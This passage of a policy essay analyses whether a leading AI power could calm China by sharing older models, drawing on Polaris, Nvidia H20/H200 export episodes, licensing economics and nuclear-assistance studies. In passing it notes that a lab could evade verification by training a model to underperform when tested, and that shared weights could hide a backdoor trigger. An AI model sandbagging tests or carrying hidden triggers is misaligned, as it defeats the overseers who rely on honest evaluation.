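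This is close to what Larson and Shevchenko expect of a state shut out of the leading club, which is to start another club and become its most important member. It could make second place at the frontier easier to accept, since a country that supplies AI to much of the world is not obviously subordinate. But an American offer could damage this source of status. China would go from giving models to receiving them, and the developing countries it supplies would know that. If the United States forbade China to pass the models on, China would also have nothing from the deal to give those countries.

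China's generosity may also have limits. Around the time of Xi's speech, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight ones. The same newspaper article describes growing confidence that China is beginning to lead in technology. It cites a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that puts China first in high-impact research in 69 of 74 critical technologies. A government that sees itself this way would probably consider a permanent second place less than it deserves, which is the condition Renshon associates with conflict.

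### Polaris: one offer, two answers

In December 1962, after the United States had cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain was relying on to keep its nuclear bombers useful, President John F. Kennedy met the British in Nassau and agreed to sell them Polaris missiles for submarines instead. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, but could use them independently when its supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy offered France similar terms that month.

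Britain accepted the American offer of Polaris missiles, but Charles de Gaulle, the French president, refused it at a press conference in January 1963. He said that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the warheads to arm them, and that placing its forces under a joint command would contradict the purpose of having its own deterrent. France developed a missile and a submarine by itself, and its first submarine patrol began in January 1972, three and a half years after Britain's.

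A practical difference between the two countries explains part of this. Britain already had hydrogen bombs and had shared nuclear information with the United States since 1958, while France did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. Polaris was therefore less useful to France at first, much as year-old models are of little use to China. But France could have built the missing parts while it waited, and de Gaulle's second reason would have applied even if France had already had them. He objected more to dependence than to a lower rank, though the two are hard to separate when independence is a mark of a great power.

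Later events suggest that it mattered how visible the help was. *The Covert French Connection* (Ullman, 1989) revealed that the United States had secretly advised France on its nuclear missiles and warheads from the early 1970s. De Gaulle had left office by then, so the change may only reflect a different president. Still, France accepted secret advice on its own weapons after publicly refusing finished American ones. For AI, this suggests a recipient might accept safety methods or advice on its own models more readily than a scheduled delivery of the leader's old ones. A secret arrangement would also be less humiliating, but it would be harder for the recipient to enforce because neither side could mention it.

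Neither answer gives much encouragement to a leader that offers older models to an adversary. Britain and France were both allies of the United States, and France still refused. It was able to refuse because American forces would have helped to defend it whether or not it bought Polaris. China would have no such protection if it refused, but it would also take a much greater risk by accepting. Britain also received an up-to-date missile, the Polaris A-3, which had entered American service only in 1964. It had far fewer missiles than the United States, 64 on four submarines against 656 on 41, but they were just as advanced. The British case therefore supports the idea that a state will accept a smaller share of the best technology more than the idea that it will accept an inferior version.

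### Parity, joint control or a shorter delay

The leader could change the offer in several ways, and they do not meet the two objections equally well.

| Change to the offer | Concern about relative gains | Concern about status |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter delay | Shrinks with the delay | Remains, because the recipient is still second |
| Each side shares with the other after the same delay | Remains while one side is ahead | Shrinks, because either side could lead |
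| Both sides slow down at the same rate | Remains, because the lead stays the same | Remains |
| Both sides stop at a common limit on capability | Shrinks as the follower reaches the limit | Shrinks as the follower reaches the limit |
| Joint laboratory | Disappears if neither side has anything better | Disappears if control is equal |

If China's objection is mainly about relative gains, the leader would give up least by shortening the delay, because it can stop shortening it once the gains are close enough. If the objection is mainly about status, shortening the delay would give up most of the leader's advantage and China would still refuse. A better offer would be reciprocal sharing, in which each country gives the other its models after the same delay. Neither country would formally be second, and the same terms would apply if China took the lead. Chinese developers already publish many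 of their models, so China would give up little. But this arrangement leaves first place open, so each country would still have a reason to compete for it. An agreement that guarantees the American lead would remove that contest, but the guarantee is what offends the state that has to come second.

A mutual slowdown does not automatically solve the problem either. If both countries slow to the same speed, China stays as far behind as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that a follow-up essay by Amodei includes a speed limit on AI's self-improvement among its principles for legislation. Such a limit would preserve the ranking if both countries observed it. A common limit on capability, like the one Japan demanded for its fleet, would let China catch up, perhaps within months, although its shortage of chips could slow it down.

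Joint control would do the most to address China's objection to second place, but only if China had a real say in what the joint laboratory built. With just a share of the laboratory's models, China would still be in second place, though better supplied. If both governments could veto new training runs, neither could use the laboratory's work to pull ahead, and China could present itself as an equal. But the United States would then have given its main rival a veto over its most important technology.

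Leading states have conceded parity before. Britain, the strongest naval power for more than a century, accepted equality with the United States in 1922, largely because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans. The United States has no comparable reason to offer China parity in AI while it expects to stay ahead. It would have more reason as the gap closed, but China would then also have more reason to think it could win.

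## Keeping an independent programme as insurance

A recipient that only half trusts the leader can accept the older models and keep a smaller research programme in case the deliveries stop. This hedge lets it avoid both racing and giving up its own work. Like insurance, the programme costs money every year, and the state hopes never to need it.

### What the premium buys

To keep an independent programme, the recipient has to pay researchers and reserve chips that could otherwise run models for paying customers. It also has to keep training large models, because much of the skill lies in noticing and fixing problems during a long run, and a team that has not done one for three years will be out of practice. Most of these models will be worse than the ones the leader delivers, so they will look like a waste of money while the deal holds.

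A recipient that keeps an independent programme recovers faster if the leader cuts it off, which makes it less vulnerable to threats to stop deliveries. It also keeps people who can judge whether a delivered model is as good as it should be.

The earlier example can show when a reserve programme is worthwhile. A recipient that stops racing gets 40 if the leader keeps its promise and −50 if the leader breaks it, while one that keeps racing gets 10. Suppose maintaining a reserve programme subtracts 5 from the recipient's payoff, and having one reduces the loss after a cut-off from 50 to 10.

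| Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Stop without insurance | Stop with insurance | Race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −14 | 5 | 10 | Race |
| 60% | 4 | 15 | 10 | Stop with insurance |
| 80% | 22 | 25 | 10 | Stop with insurance |
| 95% | 35.5 | 32.5 | 10 | Stop without insurance |

To stop racing, the recipient must think the leader's promise is at least two thirds reliable, or one half if it can keep a reserve programme as insurance. A recipient that puts the reliability at 60 per cent would therefore stop if it could keep a reserve, but not if the leader insisted on closing the whole programme. The recipient gives up the insurance only when it thinks the promise is more than 87.5 per cent reliable. If a cut-off would mean a loss of 500 and the programme would still prevent four fifths of it, that threshold rises to almost 99 per cent. A government that fears permanent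 subordination will hardly ever trust a rival that much, so a leader should expect it to keep a reserve.

The nearest real test of how far China would hedge is the American sale of AI chips that are behind the best.

### The H20 and the hope of dependence

Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, introduced the H20 in late 2023 for the Chinese market. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Nvidia cut the chip's raw computing power to comply with American export controls. This made it poor at training large models, but its memory suited it well to running them. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. In July it reversed the decision, and Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it of licences.

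Officials gave more than one reason for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested it was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Lutnick also said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. Chinese companies would then buy less from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and Huawei would find it harder to catch up.

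Rhodium Group contrasts two ways of controlling chip sales to China. The Biden administration set a fixed limit on the power of the chips China could buy, so that China would fall further behind as American chips improved. Under the alternative, which Rhodium Group calls a sliding scale, the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies can always offer China chips slightly better than its own. The sliding scale resembles lagged sharing because the recipient keeps getting newer products, though not the newest ones.

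Rhodium Group doubted that a sliding scale for American chip exports would stop China investing in its own chips. Chinese companies had learned from three years of controls to prepare for the next crackdown. The sliding scale also gave them a new reason to support Huawei, because every improvement in Huawei's chips would push Washington to allow exports of better American ones.

The same problem would arise with models if the leader set the delay according to how far behind the recipient was. If the leader always offered models three months ahead of the recipient's own, a recipient that trailed by 18 months would get models that were 15 months old. If it worked harder and cut its lag to 15 months, it would get models that were 12 months old. Its research would bring it newer models from the leader even if it never used the ones it built itself. With a fixed delay of 12 months, the same effort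 would not bring it newer models from the leader, and would be useful only as insurance or as preparation for a race.

A recipient can also use the leader's product while preparing to replace it. Huawei was reportedly working on software that would let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on Huawei's. It had done something similar with phones, where its operating system ran Android apps until the company was ready to release a version that did not need Android. Rhodium Group expected the United States to keep its controls on the machines that make advanced chips. China thus had a strong reason to hedge, since it could buy the chips but not the means of producing them, and the US commerce secretary had said he wanted it addicted to them.

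Beijing was wary of the H20 from the start. Energy efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred companies from installing it, though officials may not have enforced them. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

### The H200, licensed in Washington and rationed in Beijing

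In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. The H200 had been the best AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell generation in late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The chip was thus about a year behind the frontier when Trump made the offer. Nvidia planned to release Rubin, a still more powerful generation, in the second half of 2026.

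In January 2026 the United States began reviewing export applications for the H200 case by case, subject to security conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so the ten together could have bought about a million.

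But the Chinese government did not let them. In May Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. In early July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they explained how many they needed, why they needed them and why a Chinese chip would not do, as Feng reported in *Game-changer?* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000, a fifth of what the American licences allowed. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

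The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips allowed by the US outside mainland China. Companies could use them in Hong Kong, but the city had too few data centres and too little electricity to run so many, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. The rule therefore kept most of the chips out of use.

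AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. At the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

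A Chinese company gains at once from training on the best chips it can buy, but if the United States later cuts off supply, much of the harm falls on the whole country. Companies would therefore probably do less to protect against a cutoff than the country needs, so the state limits imports to force them to do more. Similarly, if free American models were good enough, some Chinese companies might happily stop training their own, but Beijing would not necessarily let them.

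### Nvidia's halt and the new American rules

On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, so Nvidia cannot have sold most of them in that quarter.

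Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said the board recognised that national security was changing Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia also unveiled a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. Political caution may have played a part, but Nvidia also had little reason to send more chips when Beijing was already keeping out hundreds of thousands.

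The Commerce Department's November 16 rule on advanced chips took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diverting chips to China.

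None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the H200 licences, so the new rule does not by itself explain Nvidia's halt, but it does make the halt more important. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China, and that this training may have happened in data centres abroad. China gave up less by turning away H200s while its companies could rent better chips. If the rule ends those rentals and Nvidia resumes its shipments, Beijing will have to decide again whether to turn away H200s, and doing so would hold its companies back much more.

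Parts of the American government also disagree about such controls. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its export control bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed some of them to protect relations with China. Foreign buyers therefore have to guess which department will prevail in the next dispute.

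### Why Beijing held back

Most accounts attribute the import limits to China's wish to depend less on American technology. This explanation fits the whole sequence of events, from the energy rules of 2024 to the chips left in Hong Kong. It also fits the decision to let some chips in, which analysts told Feng was meant to relieve the shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

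Protecting those chipmakers is a closely related motive. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. This is plausible because the H200s in Hong Kong could have matched most of a year's output from Huawei, China's leading supplier, and each H200 is better than a Huawei chip. Rhodium Group cites estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 that range from 200,000 to more than 700,000.

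A government that mainly feared dependence would be most reluctant to import chips it could not replace, while one that wanted to protect its chipmakers would block only the imports that competed with their products. Beijing let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. This looks more like protection. But Beijing allowed in only a small number of training chips even though companies were desperate for them, which suggests that it also worried about dependence.

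Security concerns explain less of Beijing's reluctance to allow American chips into the mainland. Beijing has said the chips could endanger cybersecurity, but it allowed H200s into some of the country's largest internet companies, which would be odd if it thought they contained back doors. It may cite security partly because that is easier to defend in public than protectionism.

China may also have been bargaining. It showed little enthusiasm for the H20 in the summer of 2025, and by December the United States had offered a much better chip. Beijing would have learned from this that refusing a chip can bring a better offer. However, the December offer followed a summit between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, so it may have had little to do with China's reluctance. The approvals of July and August 2026 came shortly before another summit, but the reported reason was soaring demand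 for computing power.

The most convincing explanation is self-reliance, with protection as the means to it. It is also the least encouraging for lagged sharing, because a shorter delay might satisfy Beijing if it was mostly bargaining, but not if it is determined to avoid relying on its main rival for an essential technology. In that case it will keep its own programme whatever the delay.

More H200s would have helped Chinese companies train better models in 2026, but the government turned most of the chips away. A state that cared only about winning the race as soon as possible would have taken every chip it could get. The import limits are good evidence that Beijing values independence enough to give up some speed, although it may also expect its own chips to help it win a longer race.

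### Where chips differ from models

The comparison has limits because chips are scarce and model weights are not. A country that wants twice as much computing power needs twice as many chips, and must replace them as they wear out. If the supplier stops selling, the installed chips keep working, but the country can no longer keep up with growing demand. Weights don't wear out, but they do become outdated. A country that receives models therefore needs less insurance against losing the models it has, and more against losing the ability to make the next one.

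Switching AI models is also usually much easier than switching chip suppliers, because developers have written years of software for Nvidia's chips and moving it to Huawei's takes a lot of work. Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers addicted would probably be even less realistic for models than it was for chips, and Beijing would have less reason to fear dependence.

Beijing could not ration weights as it can ration chips, which it can hold at the border and release 10,000 at a time. Once one company on the mainland has the weights, others can easily copy them. If the government wanted to protect Moonshot or DeepSeek from free American models, it would have to ban those models. It has already told people to remove Anthropic's models, so a ban is plausible. Weights may also raise more suspicion than chips, because developers can train a model to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger,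 and nobody can reliably rule that out by inspection.

American export law now treats chips and model weights very differently. The November rule that tightened controls on chips also abolished the special export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. This changes little in practice, because the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the category. But it suggests that the US government sees chips as the main thing to control.

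The most important difference is what the recipient gives up by refusing. Chips are an input to AI research, so a state that turns them away slows its own programme. Twelve-month-old American models would be worse than those China already makes, so it would lose almost nothing by refusing them. China's behaviour over the H200 is therefore better evidence of how much it values independence than of how it would respond to an offer of models good enough to be tempting. The episode also doesn't show what happens to a recipient's own research when supply is plentiful and reliable, because the supply of H200s was never plentiful and reliable.

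### Telling insurance from racing

A reserve programme looks to the leader a lot like an attempt to race, because it employs the same kinds of researchers, uses the same chips and trains the same sort of model. Even if the recipient sincerely intends the programme as insurance, it could change its mind a year later, with most of the preparation for racing already done.

Yet in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps sharing only because the laggard could otherwise start racing again. A reserve programme can therefore make a cut-off less likely, whereas ordinary insurance doesn't prevent the loss it covers. In the example, each percentage point of reliability is worth 0.9 to an uninsured recipient. A programme that reduced the recipient's payoff by 5 would therefore be worthwhile if it made the leader six points more likely to keep its word, even if it were useless after a cut-off.

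One way to tell an insurance programme from a racing one is to check whether the recipient trains models better than those it has received. A state that only wants insurance needs to be able to roughly match the last model it received, not surpass it. An agreement could therefore let the recipient train models up to the level of the latest shared one. If models were shared after a twelve-month delay, China's present programme would exceed that limit immediately. A laboratory could also cheat easily by hiding its best model or training it to do badly on purpose when tested.

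The use of chips would be harder to hide. A reserve programme needs only a modest share of the country's computing power for training, while a race needs as much as possible. Beijing already makes companies state how many H200 chips they want and for what purpose, and the new American rule requires overseas data centres to identify their Chinese users, according to ABC News. An agreement could build on records like these, but it would also need inspections, because a government that wanted to race could approve false records. A limit on computing power would also loosen over time, as better methods let researchers train stronger models with the same chips.

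The recipient's purchases are another clue, but an American official could in good faith read them as either insurance or racing. In 2026 the Chinese state turned away H200s, which looks like insurance, while Chinese companies bought or rented the best chips they could find, which looks like racing.

It may be more useful to ask how quickly the reserve programme could become a racing one. Suppose it would need B months to produce a frontier model, and the leader would need D months to notice the change and respond. The leader is safe only if B is longer than D. The recipient, however, needs B to be short enough that it can catch up if the leader breaks its promise. It may take N months to notice the breach and then needs B months to catch up, all within the T months the leader needs to turn its newest model into dominance. Both sides are protected only if B is longer than D and shorter than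 T − N.

Suppose T is 18 months and D is 3 months. Under a twelve-month delay, the recipient might not notice a breach for a year, so B would have to be between 3 and 6 months. Under a six-month delay, it would notice within six months, and B could be between 3 and 12 months. A shorter delay therefore makes it easier to find a reserve programme that both sides can accept. But if faster AI research cut T to 9 months, even a six-month delay would leave no suitable value of B, because any programme quick enough to protect the recipient would be too quick for the leader to stop.

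## Whether shared technology replaces a rival's own research or feeds it

A reserve programme could turn into a racing one sooner if the leader's models help to run it. The comparisons of racing with second place rest on the assumption that sharing leaves the recipient's chance of winning unchanged, but sharing could raise or lower it. A laboratory that gets a good model free has less reason to spend a year building a similar one, and if it lets its research lapse, its chance of winning falls. But it could also use the model to write code and produce training data, and spend the money it saves on reaching the frontier, which would raise its chance.

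A shared model replaces only the research that would have produced a model of about the same capability. The rival would still need its own research to overtake the leader, which is the research the leader most wants to prevent.

### How much help cancels the calming effect

In the earlier example of unconditional sharing, winning is worth 100, second place is worth 40 and racing costs 10. A recipient with a 20 per cent chance of winning gains 10 by racing if the leader shares nothing, and only 2 if it shares. If the shared models raise that chance to 30 per cent, the recipient gains 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8 by racing, so sharing discourages racing much less. If the models also cut the cost of racing from 10 to 8, the gain is 10 again, and sharing does not discourage racing at all.

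The table shows how this changes with the value of second place. The last column gives the chance of winning at which racing becomes as attractive as it was without sharing.

| Value of second place | Gain from racing at a 20% chance | Gain from racing at a 30% chance | Chance at which the calming effect is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 25% |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 33% |
| 60 | −2 | 2 | 50% |
| 80 | −6 | −4 | 100% |

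When second place is worth 60, the recipient stops racing if its chance of winning stays at 20 per cent, but it races if the shared models raise that chance above 25 per cent. The leader could make second place more valuable by sharing newer models, but these are also better research tools and could raise the recipient's chance of winning further.

This effect weakens conditional sharing less. A recipient that breaks the deal keeps the models it already has, so its chance of winning might still be 30 per cent, but racing would then be worth 20 and staying in the deal 40. Breaking the deal would be the better choice only if that chance rose above 50 per cent, though each delivery could bring it closer to that point.

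### Licensing a technology to a competitor

Economists have studied a similar choice among firms, where an established firm can license its technology to a rival that might otherwise invent something better. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, argues that such a license can replace the rival's own research. A rival that gets the license before doing its own research earns a share of today's market, so it has less to gain from an invention that would make today's product obsolete. A guaranteed second place works the same way in the example, where it cuts the prize for winning from 100 to 60.

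Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that the possibility of licensing discourages research when one firm can already produce much more cheaply than the other, but encourages it when their costs are similar. This is probably because a firm that is far behind can buy a licence instead of doing research that is unlikely to let it catch up, while a firm whose costs are close to its rival's can expect to sell its discoveries to that rival.

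China is only a few months behind, so it looks more like the close competitor whose research licensing encourages. But that encouragement depends on the prospect of selling a discovery, which would be mostly absent under lagged sharing because the leader gives its models away. The finding that licensing discourages research by a firm that is far behind seems to carry over better.

Both papers assume that a firm's current technology does not affect its ability to invent. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1995) drops this assumption and finds a "boomerang" effect, in which the licensee learns from the technology and becomes a stronger competitor.

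In Choi's model, the owner has a core technology and an inferior one. The licensee can make today's product with either, but more cheaply with the core technology. Only the core technology gives the licensee a chance, θ, of winning the race to develop the next product, which is worth V. If a contract could specify exactly what the owner must deliver, the owner would always license the core technology. The owner would expect to lose θV in the next race, but the licensee would expect to gain the same amount and would pay that much more for the licence.

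In practice nobody can write down all the know-how in a technology, so a court may be unable to tell which version the owner delivered. An owner that had already been paid could deliver the inferior one and keep its lead. The licensee can protect itself by making part of the payment a royalty on each unit it sells, because the owner then earns more if the licensee has the better technology. But a royalty raises the licensee's costs and reduces its sales. When θ or V is large, the necessary royalty is so high that the owner is better off licensing only the inferior technology.

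Choi cites some evidence that firms behave like this. A manager at Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, said the technology it licensed to outsiders was not its most advanced, and British companies in the Indian market preferred to license older generations of their expertise. This is very close to lagged sharing, except that these firms held back their newest technology to avoid strengthening a competitor and were not trying to calm one.

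An owner can also limit the damage with a grant-back clause, which obliges the licensee to hand over any improvements it makes. A survey that Choi cites found such clauses in 43 per cent of licensing agreements. The clause also makes the licensee less eager to do research, since it can no longer use its invention to take the owner's market. In a version of Choi's model where the two firms' markets are equally valuable, a licensee with the core technology and no grant-back clause has a 40 per cent chance of developing the next product if research costs up to twice the value of the prize. The chance falls to 25 per cent with the clause, and to zero if the licensee has only the inferior technology.

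A recipient state could similarly promise to share with the leader any improvements it makes to the models it receives. Chinese developers already do part of this by publishing their models' weights. But the promise would matter most if the recipient had just overtaken the leader, and by then the leader would have little power to enforce it.

### When a lagging firm gives up

*Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008), a discussion paper from the US Justice Department, divides research into steps, which makes its model closer to a series of AI generations. Two firms each pay a constant cost for research and complete the steps at random intervals. The first to finish every step earns monopoly profits until the other finishes too, and then both earn lower duopoly profits. A firm that is ahead can sell the other a completed step, and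 a firm that falls behind can drop out for good.

After the leader has finished, the laggard continues only if the duopoly profit would repay the cost of its remaining steps. With two steps left, it continues if the duopoly profit is at least c(r/α)(2 + r/α), where c is the cost of research per period, α is the rate at which a firm completes steps, and r is the rate at which it discounts future profits. The table uses one of the paper's numerical examples, with c = 0.5, α = 0.5 and r = 0.2.

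| Steps the laggard has left | Lowest duopoly profit per period at which it continues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.87 |

Sharing technology can keep a rival in a race it would otherwise have left. Suppose the duopoly profit is 0.4. A laggard with two steps left gives up, but it continues if it gets one of them from the leader at a low enough price. The shared step replaces one piece of the laggard's research and makes the next piece worth doing.

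A more valuable second place also keeps the laggard in Erkal and Minehart's race, whereas it discouraged racing in the earlier example. The results differ because Erkal and Minehart's laggard earns nothing until it finishes its own project, while the recipient under lagged sharing gets second place without doing any research. A leader that wants to replace its rival's research should therefore deliver finished models that the rival can use immediately, and avoid sharing methods that only bring the rival closer to finishing its own.

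The leader may also refuse to share in the hope that the laggard will drop out. Erkal and Minehart find that this can lead firms to withhold an early step but share a later one. For other parameter values, firms share early to keep the laggard in, because the laggard might finish first and the firms can divide the gain through the licence fee. If the laggard would never drop out, firms become less willing to share as the project nears completion. In the numerical example, with a duopoly profit of 0.5 and a monopoly profit of 2, they share the first of two steps but not the second. In an earlier version of the paper, Erkal and Minehart (2007) find that firms are more willing to share when the gap between them is smaller.

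### What carries over to states

Most of these results depend on payments that a court can enforce. In Erkal and Minehart's model, firms share technology whenever sharing raises their combined profits, because the lagging firm can pay the leader a fee. Money could hardly compensate a state for losing its military lead, and no court could make its rival pay or stop the rival from misusing the technology.

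Choi's result about delivering an inferior version carries over best to rival states, because it arises where courts cannot enforce the agreement. The remedy, a royalty, does not carry over, because it makes the owner want the licensee to use the technology as much as possible, while a leading state may well lose when its rival makes more use of a powerful model. Without enforcement, the leader will probably share only what it thinks will not help its rival overtake it.

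Gallini's result applies only if the shared technology is of little use in research. That assumption is reasonable for a system that reads medical scans, but much less so for a general AI model, which can write software for experiments and produce training examples for other models.

A firm leaves a race that it expects to lose money on, but a government can fund research at a loss for decades if it thinks its security depends on it. Beijing could protect its AI laboratories as it has protected its chipmakers. Sharing technology would therefore probably replace less of a rival's own research when the rival is a state than when it is a firm. For the same reason, a rival state may not give up even if the leader shares nothing.

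### Whether nuclear help led to nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear assistance offers some evidence about how states respond to shared technology. Since the 1950s, governments have helped each other with reactors, training and fuel for civil use. Recipients should have been less likely to seek a bomb if this help satisfied them, and more likely to if it gave them skills and equipment they could use in a weapons programme.

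Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to obtain a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann found the link even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and supported the finding with case studies of India and Pakistan.

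*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examined a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which covers bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It found that such transfers were an important factor in which countries obtained nuclear weapons. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) found that countries that received technical aid on the fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency were also more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons.

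*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) disputes the general link. It tests whether countries with power reactors were more likely to start a weapons programme, using data for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. The table gives the unadjusted results, with the number of programmes started calculated from the percentages.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
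|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or being built | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or being built | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Counting reactors under construction more than reverses the result, but the higher figure comes from only four weapons programmes, including Iran's, which started while work on its reactor was suspended. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After adjusting for this, Miller estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is better evidence against a large effect than against any effect.

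Miller and Fuhrmann also measure different things. Miller counts reactors that a country had built or was building, while Fuhrmann counts agreements, and more than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Training and advice could make a weapons programme easier even if a large energy industry makes a government reluctant to start one.

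Miller gives two reasons for that reluctance. Inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies watch nuclear energy programmes, so a weapons programme alongside one is harder to hide. A country with nuclear energy also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that imported its fuel could lose part of its electricity supply if it tried to build a bomb.

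A rival that relied on the leader for chips, or for access to an AI model through an interface, would be in a similar position to a country that imported reactor fuel. A rival with the model's weights would not depend on the leader in this way, and could also use the weights in its own research. Sharing weights therefore risks advancing a rival's programme, as nuclear help may have done, while creating less of the dependence that may have restrained countries that received reactors.

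### Who asked for help and who received it

All these findings are hard to interpret because governments did not hand out nuclear help at random. Some recipients may have already wanted a bomb and asked for civil help because it would be useful for building one. Of the ten countries in Miller's data that had an energy programme at some point while seeking nuclear weapons, five began building power reactors only after their weapons programmes had started.

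Suppliers also had reasons for choosing the countries they helped. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they used civil nuclear help to strengthen their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the supplier was a democracy, other democracies. These choices could bias the statistics in either direction. Help could look more dangerous than it was because a country that shares an enemy with its supplier may want a bomb for that reason, or safer than it was because an ally under its supplier's protection has less need of one.

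Gibbons argues from case studies that offers of nuclear technology did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the statistical studies suggest, because joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it harder for a country to decide later to build a bomb. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined partly to get Western nuclear technology. But countries that accepted such an offer may already have had little interest in a bomb, so the case studies also have a selection problem.

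Both findings can be right, since help could persuade a government to give up weapons now and also make it more capable of building them if it changed its mind. The supplier's influence may also fade. Egypt now buys its nuclear technology from Russia and China and has not accepted the strictest form of international inspection. China already has its own AI models, so an American offer would give the United States less influence than nuclear suppliers had in the 1960s.

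Most of the recipients were also friendly to their suppliers and far behind them. The Soviet Union's help to China in the 1950s comes closest to aiding a future rival, and it went into a weapons programme that China had already decided on.

### The case for keeping China further behind

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic argues that the United States should widen its lead. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of China's, and thinks the right policies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its view, Chinese laboratories have enough talent, energy and data but too few chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

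Anthropic thinks China has stayed close in two ways. Its laboratories get American chips by smuggling them or using data centres abroad, and they learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and that they also use American models to speed up their research. In its scenario where China has almost caught up by 2028, continued access to American models is one of the causes. Lagged sharing would give China a legal form of the access that Anthropic wants to cut off.

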